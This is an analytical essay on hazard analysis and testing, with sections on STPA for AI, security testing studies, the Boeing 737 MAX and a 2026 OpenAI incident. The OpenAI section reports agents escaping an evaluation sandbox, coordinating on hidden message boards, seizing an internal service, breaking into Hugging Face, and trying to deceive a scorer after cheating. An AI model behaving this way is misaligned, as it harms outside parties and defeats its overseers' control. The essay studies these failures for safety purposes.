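In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They developed it on three cases: a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and the use of text-to-image models to draw storyboards. The storyboard case has the same six losses as the 2023 study, so it is not entirely new evidence.

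The sepsis case is the clearest example of a hazard that a model test would miss. Even if an audit found the warnings accurate enough, a doctor could still misdiagnose a baby after trusting a warning too much or misunderstanding it. The hospital's rules also matter, because the system only advises doctors if they may ignore its warnings but partly controls them if they have to act. The model and its accuracy on a fixed set of patient records would be the same under either rule.

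PHASE also has analysts look for losses that occur because a model's abilities change faster than its safeguards, which is close to H-4. Rismani and colleagues consider such scenarios unique to AI, but that seems too strong because Leveson and Thomas already include control rules that become inadequate as a system changes. Still, few engineers have to deal with a component that improves as often as an AI model does.

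None of the three cases involved an AI agent. Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues have since extended the approach to agents that work inside AI companies and can affect the safeguards themselves. One of the eight hazards for the generic company is that the agent influences the criteria people use to evaluate it. This can happen without scheming. If the agent writes much of the company's code, including its software tests, reviewers will gradually start to judge its new work against its old work, and any consistent mistake in the old work will look normal to them.

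### Are the hazards real, and who would find them first?

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that capability evaluations and other model tests would have revealed none of their findings. For many of the findings, this is true almost by definition, since running a model can't reveal who has the authority to pause it. But a company can also test its procedures with drills or audit its records. And as the missing image filter shows, a problem outside the model can still affect the results of a model test.

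Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified exist in practice, and that developers should check each one against their actual controls. Rismani and colleagues compared the hazards in their three cases with published research and consulted experts, which makes the hazards more plausible but does not show how often they occur.

Other industries offer somewhat better evidence. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. However, they developed STPA themselves, and their handbook gives no details of these cases. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects that, if known earlier, would probably have made it possible to prevent at least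 four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight, but the incidents did happen.

Neither example includes a count of false alarms, meaning listed hazards that never mattered. Without one, success at finding the causes of accidents is hard to interpret, because a long enough list will contain the cause of almost any accident. Carlucci and colleagues did discard two of their FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control. A developer with access to its own records might discard many more.

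False alarms are also a practical problem for testers, who cannot turn 250 scenarios into 250 tests. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because they had no data on how often things go wrong. If a company's analysts handed over such a list unranked, most of the threats on it would go untested, and a more thorough hazard analysis would widen the gap between the two teams. STPA helps a little because it links every scenario to a hazard and a loss, so analysts can start with the worst losses. But the choice also depends on which tests are feasible and what they cost, which is a good reason to involve testers in it.

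A joined team might not have found these hazards sooner. The researchers worked mostly from outside, and Carlucci and colleagues found the lack of inside information less of an obstacle than they had feared. An analyst who worked alongside the evaluators would know when their reports arrive, and could quickly confirm or dismiss the "late" scenario in the table. But that analyst might also be too used to late reports to think of listing them as a hazard.

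Leveson and Thomas argue against isolating safety work. In their experience, safety specialists who work apart from the engineers often find design flaws too late to fix, and then spend their time looking for arguments that the flaws do not need fixing. Testers who first see a model just before release are in a similar position. But separate teams could also start early and stay in contact.

Because analysts notice different things, Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analyse the same system and compare their lists. The comparison could also give a rough idea of how many hazards they have missed. Suppose one analyst lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first one's hazards. If the second analyst's 30 hazards are also about half of all the hazards, there are about 60 in total, and the two analysts have found 50 of them.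 The true number is probably higher, since some hazards are hard for everybody to see. A company could make the same estimate from its analysts' hazards and its testers' findings if both teams examined the same system.

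## Comparative studies from software security

Outsiders can rarely compare an AI company's threat models with its test results, but researchers in software security have made similar comparisons for ordinary programs. They used threat models and penetration tests, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, and counted the vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) that analysts and testers found and missed. The STPA studies of AI systems could not provide such counts. The software security studies are small, and they compare methods, not ways of organizing teams.

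### Two ways to connect analysis and testing

In risk-based testing, analysts rank the risks and testers concentrate on the worst ones, which produces a list of vulnerabilities to fix. In test-based risk analysis, analysts use test results to correct their own estimates and revise the risk model. Both usually start with a list of threats, because testers need something to try.

In 2014, Gencer Erdogan and four colleagues reviewed published methods for combining risk analysis with testing. They found 22 methods for testing guided by risk analysis and only 2 for risk analysis corrected by testing, according to Erdogan's doctoral thesis, *CORAL* (2015). Most lacked a proper evaluation. Some publications offered only a small worked example, and only a handful of methods had been tried in an industrial project. Security researchers had apparently put much more effort into getting threats tested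 than into getting test findings back to the analysts. The imbalance may be smaller in practice, since analysts can update a risk model after a test without following a published method.

Erdogan also describes a practical obstacle to risk-based testing. Analysts tended to state risks in business terms, such as a leak of customers' data, but testers need to know which message to tamper with and in which part of the program. Most methods gave testers little help in working out these details from the business risk. In Erdogan's own method, CORAL, testers draw each attack as a sequence of messages between the attacker and the system, then reuse the drawing as the test.

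### Do testers find more where analysts see more risk?

In *Evaluation of the CORAL Approach for Risk-driven Security Testing*, Erdogan, Stølen and Aagedal (2016) tried CORAL on a web application that manages employees' shares and share options. They examined two features and identified 21 risks. For each, they estimated how often it would occur and how much harm it would do, and combined the two into a risk level from 1 to 9.

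In one scenario, a malicious user intercepts a request and changes a setting in it to reach a restricted part of the system. The testers expected 20 to 50 attempts a year and expected 80% of them to succeed, which gives 16 to 40 incidents a year.

The client wanted tests of every risk at level 6 or above, which meant 11 of the 21. The researchers then tested the other 10 for comparison.

| | Level 6 or above | Below level 6 |
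|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | 11 | 10 |
| Test cases | 18 | 13 |
| Vulnerabilities found | 11 (4 medium severity, 7 low) | 2 (both low) |
| Vulnerabilities per risk | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Vulnerabilities per test case | 0.61 | 0.15 |

Skipping the lower risks would have cut the number of test cases by 42% and missed 2 of the 13 vulnerabilities, neither of them serious, which seems a good trade-off. However, the attack with the changed setting was at level 6, and Erdogan reports that it failed, so an average of 1.0 does not mean that every severe risk was real.

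Both of the vulnerabilities that the tester would have missed came from one lower-ranked risk, which the researchers tested with access to the source code. They tested only one severe risk this way, and it also yielded two vulnerabilities. Without the source code, 10 severe risks yielded 9 vulnerabilities and 9 lower-ranked risks yielded none. One risk of each kind tested with the source code is far too few to support a conclusion, but the ranking may be better at predicting what an outside attacker would find than what someone who can read the code would find. AI developers who give testers deeper access to a model than the public has should consider this before they drop the lowest-ranked threats.

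There are also reasons to expect worse results elsewhere. The method's inventors did the analysis, ranking and tests themselves. They knew which risks they had rated severe, so they may have looked harder for vulnerabilities there. They had also analysed the same application in 2011, so they knew it better than most testers would.

Erdogan and colleagues treat the result as a sign that their risk levels were accurate, but each level combines frequency with harm, and a count of vulnerabilities is weak evidence of harm. An AI company could rate a threat as severe because it might kill many people, test for it, find no vulnerabilities, and still be right about the rating.

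The client had previously paid for commercial penetration tests. It confirmed that those tests had identified 16 of the 21 risks and that the CORAL list left out nothing relevant. This is the study's closest comparison between people who both analyse and test and outside testers, and the people who did both found five more risks. However, the researchers never saw the earlier reports and relied on the client's word. They also do not describe how the earlier testers worked, and those testers may have had a threat model too.

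### What testing changes in a risk model

Erdogan, Seehusen and Li (2013), in *An Evaluation of a Test-driven Security Risk Analysis Method*, studied the opposite direction, from tests back to the analysis. The system was a mobile application for financial services. In workshops with the client, the analysts described 24 threat scenarios and 26 risks, and listed 13 suspected vulnerabilities.

They tested only 8 of the 24 scenarios directly. To choose them, they scored each scenario for severity (*S*, from 2 to 10), for how easy it would be to test (*T*, from 1 to 5) and for how unsure they were of its likelihood (*U*, from 0 to 5). In their worked example, the priority is

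*S*/2 + *T* + *U*.

In one scenario from the example, an attacker slips database commands into a web form. With *S* = 6, *T* = 5 and *U* = 3, its priority is 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. An attack that was just as severe and uncertain but very hard to test (*T* = 1) would score only 7.

Including uncertainty is a good idea because it directs testers to where their results are most likely to change the analysis. Including ease of testing saves effort, but it also moves threats down the list for reasons unrelated to their danger. The researchers give the example of tricking employees, which testers may consider unethical. At an AI company, influence operations would probably move down the list in the same way.

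The tests covered 11 of the 13 suspected vulnerabilities and confirmed 7. Testers also found one that nobody had suspected, which gave a known attack a new route to a known risk. Erdogan and colleagues believe that no amount of extra analysis would have uncovered it. In the last step of their method, the analysts review the test results and update the risk model. Without that step, the new vulnerability could easily have been left out of the model.

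The four unconfirmed suspicions give a rough idea of how many false alarms analysts raise, although a failed attack does not prove that a vulnerability is absent. The testers looked only where the analysts had pointed them, so the confirmation rate of seven in eight does not measure the share of all vulnerabilities that analysts can foresee.

None of the likelihoods or risk levels changed after the tests. The researchers take this as evidence that the analysis had been accurate. The five-step likelihood scale may also explain the result, because only a serious finding could move an estimate by a full step. The analysts also judged whether the findings were serious enough to change their own estimates. In the 2011 project, test results did change the likelihoods, so the outcome varies even when much the same people use the same approach.

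### Different methods, different vulnerabilities

Using different methods on the same software can show how much they overlap. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. In systematic testing, people wrote test cases from a published security standard and ran them. In exploratory testing, people attacked the system in whatever way seemed promising. In the other two methods, automatic tools either attacked the running system or scanned its source code.

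| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Found by no other method | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code scan | 823 | 822 | 142 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Automated attack | 23 | 13 | 17 |

The four methods found 1,033 different vulnerabilities, only 30 of which were found by more than one method. The code scan found most of the 1,033, and most of its findings were minor. But of the 211 vulnerabilities that people or tools found by attacking the running system, 181 were each found by only one method.

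Systematic and exploratory testing are the closest counterparts to fixed AI evaluations and red-teaming. With 131 test cases, the systematic testers found at least one vulnerability in every category the study covered from a standard list of web security risks. The exploratory testers found five times as many vulnerabilities, but 119 of their 165 more severe ones were of one type, in which an attacker gets the system to run or store malicious input. Exploration therefore found many more examples of a few problems, but lacked the breadth of the written test cases. Testers with a threat model written for OpenMRS might have done better than those with a general standard.

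The comparison of totals is unfair to systematic testing, because 62 students did the exploring. In an earlier study with far fewer explorers, Austin and colleagues (2013) got the opposite result. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* reports that they used the same four methods on three smaller medical records systems and found more vulnerabilities with systematic testing than with exploration. According to Elder and colleagues, six explorers spent a combined 30 hours on one of the systems and found eight vulnerabilities. On each of the other two, a single explorer spent about 15 hours and found at most one vulnerability.

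Counting rules matter at least as much as the number of testers. Austin and colleagues reported 710 vulnerabilities from an automated attack on one system, while Elder and colleagues reported 23 from automated attacks on the much larger OpenMRS. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier study counted every correct alert from the tool as a separate vulnerability. Their own tools raised 787 correct alerts, which they grouped by cause into the 23 vulnerabilities. An AI company that judged its testers by the number of findings could be misled in the same way, for instance if a red team reported 50 prompts that all exploited one weakness.

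The ranking of the methods is therefore a poor guide for choosing between them. The small overlap is a more reliable result, since it appeared in both studies. It supports the earlier argument for separation, that people who use different methods miss different things.

In the earlier study, the methods mostly found different vulnerabilities even without separate teams. Austin used all four methods on two of the systems, with a group's help for some of the exploratory testing, and a colleague handled the third. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by having one team use several methods.

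### Two groups of analysts, one design

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of doing the analysis itself. Seven automotive industry experts, in two groups, examined a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. Both groups used versions of STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, such as tampering with data or pretending to be somebody else. Each group had one training session and then two analysis sessions of up to three hours.

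The risk-last group went through the whole design, listed threats, and ranked them at the end. The risk-first group first decided what most needed protection, then looked only for threats to those things.

| | Risk-last group (3 people) | Risk-first group (4 people) | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |
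| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 | |

The two groups were about equally productive when measured by correct threats found per hour, which counts a trivial threat as much as a severe one. The rates imply that the risk-last group worked for about four hours and the risk-first group for about five. On that basis, the risk-last group found 1 high-priority threat per hour and the risk-first group found 1.6.

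The risk-last group found three of its four high-priority threats in the first session, while the risk-first group was still working on priorities and found only one. Testers who needed a list at that point would have got a better one from the risk-last group. By the end of the second session, however, the risk-first group had found all four of the risk-last group's high-priority threats and four more.

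The vague entries would have caused trouble in a handover. One of them reads: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The group agreed that this could happen but did not discuss how, so a tester who received the entry would have to work out the attack from scratch. More than half of the group's 27 entries had the same problem. The risk-first group described the same threat by specifying what data an attacker could collect and what the attacker could do with it. Analysts and testers on one team could clarify a vague entry in a quick conversation, but separate teams would need a rule about how much detail each threat must include.

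Only one group used each method, so it is impossible to tell whether the method or the people made the difference. The risk-first group had an extra member, a trainee, and someone in the other group arrived half an hour late for the second session. Tuma also decided which threats were correct and how important they were, although industry experts checked these judgements.

As with two analysts' hazard lists, the overlap between the two groups' lists gives a rough estimate of the total, 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 threats. The groups found 19 between them, so about seven would remain. For high-priority threats the estimate is 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, which would mean the risk-first group found them all. But both groups worked from the same documents and the same six types of threat. They could easily have both missed a severe threat that fitted none of the six, and the estimate would not account for it.

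### Comparing teams instead of methods

None of these studies shows whether analysts and testers should work together. In the two CORAL-related studies, the same researchers took part in both the analysis and the testing. Elder and colleagues and Austin and colleagues compared ways of finding vulnerabilities, and Tuma and colleagues compared two groups of analysts without any testers. None of the researchers passed a threat model from one team to another and counted what was lost, or measured the effect of purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work side by side.

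A direct comparison would not have to be very expensive. Researchers could plant flaws in a system and give copies to 20 teams of six, each with three analysts and three testers. In half the teams, all six people would work in one room, while in the other half, the analysts and testers could exchange only documents. All the teams would use the same methods, so that differences in method could not explain the results. For an AI system, the researchers could plant a hidden behaviour in the model and a gap in the safeguards around it.

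Since the researchers would know about every flaw, they could count how many both sides missed and how many one side found but the team left out of its final report. Both numbers had to be made up for the handover calculation. If each person spent nine hours on the exercise, as in the study by Tuma and colleagues, the trial would take 1,080 hours of expert time, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Elder and colleagues spent more than that on OpenMRS. But a nine-hour exercise would have no launch date or budget disputes, so it would probably underestimate how often handovers fail at a real company.

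## Accident investigations: the Boeing 737 MAX and OpenAI's 2026 testing incident

Accident investigators study organizations with real deadlines and budgets, and they can often obtain internal records and interview the people involved. Two cases are closely relevant to the split between hazard analysis and testing. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had earlier strengthened part of the plane's control software in response to flight tests, but key safety engineers at the regulator did not know about the change. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs about six weeks earlier.

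### The software and its hazard rating

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed 13 minutes after take-off, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed after six minutes.

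Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. This version could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A major failure adds to the crew's work and reduces safety margins, but the crew should be able to cope. As with the software levels in DO-178C, the rating determines what engineers have to do next. Regulators do not accept a design in which one fault can cause a catastrophe, but they may accept a single sensor if its failure would only be major.

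The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's test pilots took about 10 seconds to respond, with a catastrophic result. Even if that response was unusually slow, it contradicted the assumption behind the rating, because a hazard analyst has to consider slow pilots as well as typical ones.

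### The 2016 change

During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also needed help at low speed, so its engineers extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit on stabilizer movement from about 0.6 to about 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was an international panel of experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its letter to the FAA, in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), described MCAS as having gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

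At low speed the air pushes less hard on the tail, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. This explains part of the increase, and an engineer could have thought the hazard was much the same as before. But the higher limit also made slow reactions more dangerous. MCAS moved the stabilizer at roughly 0.27 degrees per second, which gives the following figures for a single activation.

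| | Limit of 0.6 degrees | Limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| Movement after 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

With the old limit, the stabilizer would have stopped moving before a pilot with a four-second reaction time did anything, so a ten-second reaction time would have made no difference to how far it moved. With the new limit, it would have moved more than twice as far in ten seconds as in four. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so the total movement could exceed the limit. Anyone who repeated the hazard assessment after the change would have had a new reason to ask how quickly pilots respond.

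They would also have needed a more realistic test. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulations of a mistaken MCAS activation had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots in the two crashes had to work out what was wrong while the control column shook and several other warnings went off. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA re-examine its standards for pilots' reaction times, because they may not allow for several alarms at once or for pilots being startled. Boeing had also removed references to MCAS from the material that pilots received, so crews could not look it up.

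### Who knew about the change

In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published an audit of how the FAA had certified the MAX. The OIG concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that communication gaps had made certification less effective. Its most important finding about separate teams was that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers did not.

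| Who | What they had to decide or do | What they knew before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approve the design of MCAS | Did not fully understand it, according to the House committee's staff |
| FAA flight-test staff | Test the aircraft | Knew about the change |
| Key FAA certification engineers | Judge whether the design met the safety rules | Did not know about the change |
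| FAA staff responsible for pilot training | Decide how much training pilots needed | Did not know about the change |
| Airline pilots | Respond if MCAS activated by mistake | Had no description of MCAS |

This was a clear handover failure. People who had seen the test results knew something that colleagues at the same agency who relied on the hazard analysis needed. The comparison with analysts and testers at an AI company is inexact, though, because the FAA's certification engineers reviewed Boeing's hazard analysis and did not write their own. Boeing knew both the original rating and the new limit, so it had the first opportunity to revise the analysis, and the FAA's engineers were a second check.

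The inspector general made 14 recommendations, two of which the FAA has yet to complete. One of those two is to keep a formal record of the "parameters, procedures, and outcomes" of flight tests by the group that evaluates how pilots will operate a new aircraft. This would leave the teams as they are but ensure that other people can use the test results.

Better communication before certification would have given the FAA a chance to prevent the crashes, but its response to the first crash suggests that it might not have taken that chance. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews how to deal with a runaway stabilizer. By then the engineers knew what MCAS could do, but the FAA still relied on pilots to recognize the problem and respond in time, and the second crash happened four months later.

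### Other explanations for the crashes

Investigators have offered several explanations unrelated to how Boeing or the FAA organized their teams. The House committee's staff put much of the blame on pressure to build and sell the aircraft. One of Boeing's design goals was to let pilots of earlier 737s switch to the MAX without simulator training. A more serious hazard rating could have threatened that goal, so managers had a commercial reason to leave the rating alone, and a combined team of analysts and testers would have worked for the same managers.

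Delegated certification is another explanation. The FAA authorizes some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, and the inspector general found that this arrangement does not ensure that they are independent enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was concerned that the arrangement's bureaucracy might stifle necessary communication. Moving FAA and Boeing staff closer together would help communication but might make the Boeing employees less independent. The integrated arrangement that IEEE describes, in which checkers keep their own managers but work beside the developers, is meant to solve both problems.

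According to the inspector general, Boeing did not submit certification documents that detailed the change to MCAS. A joint meeting or a checklist would probably have caught the omission if an engineer had overlooked the documents, but uncovering a change that somebody wanted to keep quiet would have taken people with the authority to demand the information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accuses Boeing's management of a lack of transparency, which suggests that carelessness was not the only problem.

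Finally, a manufacturer that changes an approved design has to reassess only the changed parts and whatever they affect, not the whole aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it works for separate changes but deals poorly with their combined effects. It recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the complete aircraft, including its crew. An analyst who did this for MCAS would have had to consider what the pilots would see and hear if the sensor failed.

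The investigators differ in how strongly they connect communication to the crashes. The inspector general reports communication gaps as a finding. The international panel only asks whether inadequate communication was "partly responsible", and it had about five months for its review. The House staff had 18 months and an estimated 600,000 pages of records, but they all worked for one party and wrote the harshest account. All three give reasons to think the FAA's internal handover failure mattered, but none shows that it was the main cause.

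### What OpenAI staff saw before the break-in

In the second accident, the product caused the harm while it was being tested. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no open access to the internet. The main sources for what staff knew are OpenAI's technical report and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day.

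| Date in 2026 | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | During training, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an automatic alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and identified a message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
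| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service; they shut it down and began repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the evaluation and connect its own agents to the break-in |
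| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement |

The leaders of the 5 July response did not know that the message board existed or understand what communication between agents meant, although two groups at OpenAI had already seen the board. The June responders had identified it while investigating a security alert, but this information was not passed on to the next security response eight days later. A handover can evidently fail even when it does not cross a boundary between analysts and testers.

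The July responders fixed the problem they thought they had. They blocked the route that agents had used to gain control, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. But agents soon set up another board. If the leaders had known about the first one, they could have asked before the restart whether agents could still communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". A security specialist would naturally look for the flaw that let an intruder in, while a specialist in model behaviour might have been more interested in why agents with separate tasks were helping each other.

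OpenAI does not say which team saw the warning signs in May or whom that team told, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members were testers, researchers or security staff. OpenAI also does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. The most important omission for a study of handover failures is the employees' reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of it.

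The outside investigation covered the agents' actions and reasoning in great detail, but the evidence about what staff did still comes mostly from OpenAI's own account. Two researchers from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they reviewed came from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process.

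### The test as a hazard

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Barnett and Thiergart call for this when they say that evaluators must try as hard as a real attacker. Turning safeguards off also makes the test more dangerous, because a capable model runs with fewer restrictions than customers would face.

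The tasks added another danger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700)). OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. The research model that led the attack was one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

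Some agents kept looking for ways to deceive the scorer after they had obtained the right answer by cheating. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

An STPA analyst could have treated the evaluation as a system with its own hazards. One unsafe control action would be that the evaluators let an agent continue when its task has no solution, which is a case of continuing an action too long. The analyst would then have to write loss scenarios explaining how the evaluators could fail to notice, and might require a time limit or a way for the agent to report a broken task. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification in such situations.

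OpenAI had considered the possibility of an escape. The sandbox had controls to prevent unauthorized network activity, and OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox. In the earlier table of four situations, unauthorized internet access was therefore a hazard that analysts had described and somebody had tested. Cooperation between agents in separate runs was apparently an unmodelled finding, since OpenAI calls it unexpected. The team that observed both in late May had thus seen a new kind of behaviour and the failure of an existing control, and the importance of that failure was easy to see.

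*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already indicated that the models could carry out such an attack. An evaluation team could have used those scores to ask whether its own test environment would contain the models. Threat modellers who consider only what people might do with a model after release would not have asked that question.

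### Warnings that executives rejected

Missing information may not be the main explanation for the OpenAI incident. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures.

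In this case the warning reached people who could act on it, and they decided not to, so putting analysts and testers on one team would not have helped. The missing monitoring mattered later. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in the incident.

The commercial pressure explanation is uncertain for two reasons. The evidence for it comes from emails that reporters viewed and from unnamed employees. Also, the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch date depended on testing it quickly. However, OpenAI ran the same evaluation on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the environment the two models shared had the weaknesses that the employees were worried about.

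### How far the two cases match

In both cases, someone inside the responsible organization had a finding that should have changed the hazard analysis, but the analysis did not change before people or other companies were harmed. Boeing changed its design as a result of flight tests but kept the old hazard rating. OpenAI's staff saw how its agents behaved, repaired part of the damage, and restarted the same evaluation without fully understanding what had gone wrong.

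Boeing also had much more time than OpenAI to catch the problem. More than two years passed between the change to MCAS and the first crash, so even an annual review that compared flight-test results with hazard ratings could have caught it. At OpenAI, the break-in came about six weeks after the first observation and four days after the evaluations restarted. A weekly exchange between testers and analysts would have given the May observers about six opportunities to report what they had seen. If they had missed all of those, a weekly meeting after 7 July might have come too late to make a difference.

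At each organization, an assumption also made a serious finding seem manageable. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly. OpenAI's on-call staff may have assumed that the sandbox would contain whatever the agents were doing, although the company has not published their reasons. In either case, passing on the fact alone ("MCAS can now move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees" or "agents are leaving each other notes") would not have been enough unless the recipient also knew which assumption it cast doubt on.

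### What looks obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. Accident investigators are especially prone to it because they start with the outcome and search backwards for signs that pointed to it. They find the 10-second simulator test among all of Boeing's simulator tests and the June alert among all of OpenAI's alerts, and both stand out far more than they did at the time.

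OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether it should have responded earlier. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the accompanying summary it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further and reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them. "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while the other two wordings imply that staff made a mistake.

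One way to limit hindsight bias is to ask what people could have concluded from what they knew at the time. On 27 June, the responders traced an alert about suspicious network activity to a test in which agents were trying to hack software. They could easily have taken this as a sign that the test was working. The observation in late May is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's staff saw the agents using the internet when the company had forbidden it, which was a problem whatever happened next. The fourfold increase in what MCAS could do likewise called for a review of the hazard rating, even if no aircraft had ever crashed. The simulator test is less clear, because Boeing may have had many quick responses to weigh against one slow one.

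Claims about what would have prevented an accident also need scrutiny. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the comparison gives them an advantage they would not have had in July. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI let the run continue after receiving an alert two weeks before the break-in.

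### The handovers nobody investigates

Accident reports are also a selected sample. If an FAA test pilot tells a certification engineer about a design change and the engineer corrects the hazard rating, no committee investigates. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that US airlines had one passenger death in more than 10 years, a period overseen by the same regulator with the same divisions between its staff. Evidently, a system with separate teams can have a very good safety record. Perhaps their handovers nearly always worked, or perhaps other protections made up for the ones that failed, but we can't tell which from the crash reports.

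The selection also affects the verdict on OpenAI's on-call staff. Suppose, as an invented example, that they deal with 500 suspicious alerts from evaluations in a year, and two of these come before a serious incident. If they pause the run for every alert and lose one day of testing each time, they lose 500 days to prevent two incidents. That is worthwhile only if an average incident does more harm than losing 250 days of testing. If 20 of the alerts were serious, the threshold would be 25 days. After the real incident, OpenAI stopped all work with the research model, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, so the consequences of being wrong are clearly serious. But the company has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

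Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The three companies probably did not organize their analysts and testers in the same way. If so, the common cause is more likely to be that models had become too capable for the environments in which companies tested them. This comparison is rough because it does not account for how each company divided the work, and it leaves out companies that ran similar tests without an incident.

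### Would one team have acted differently?

A joined team at the FAA would probably have closed the gap that the inspector general found, because certification engineers working alongside flight-test staff would likely have heard that MCAS had become four times as powerful. They might not have changed the rating, though. They would still have needed to question the four-second assumption, and Boeing held the simulator result that contradicted it. The team would have had to ask Boeing for evidence and have the power to insist on getting it.

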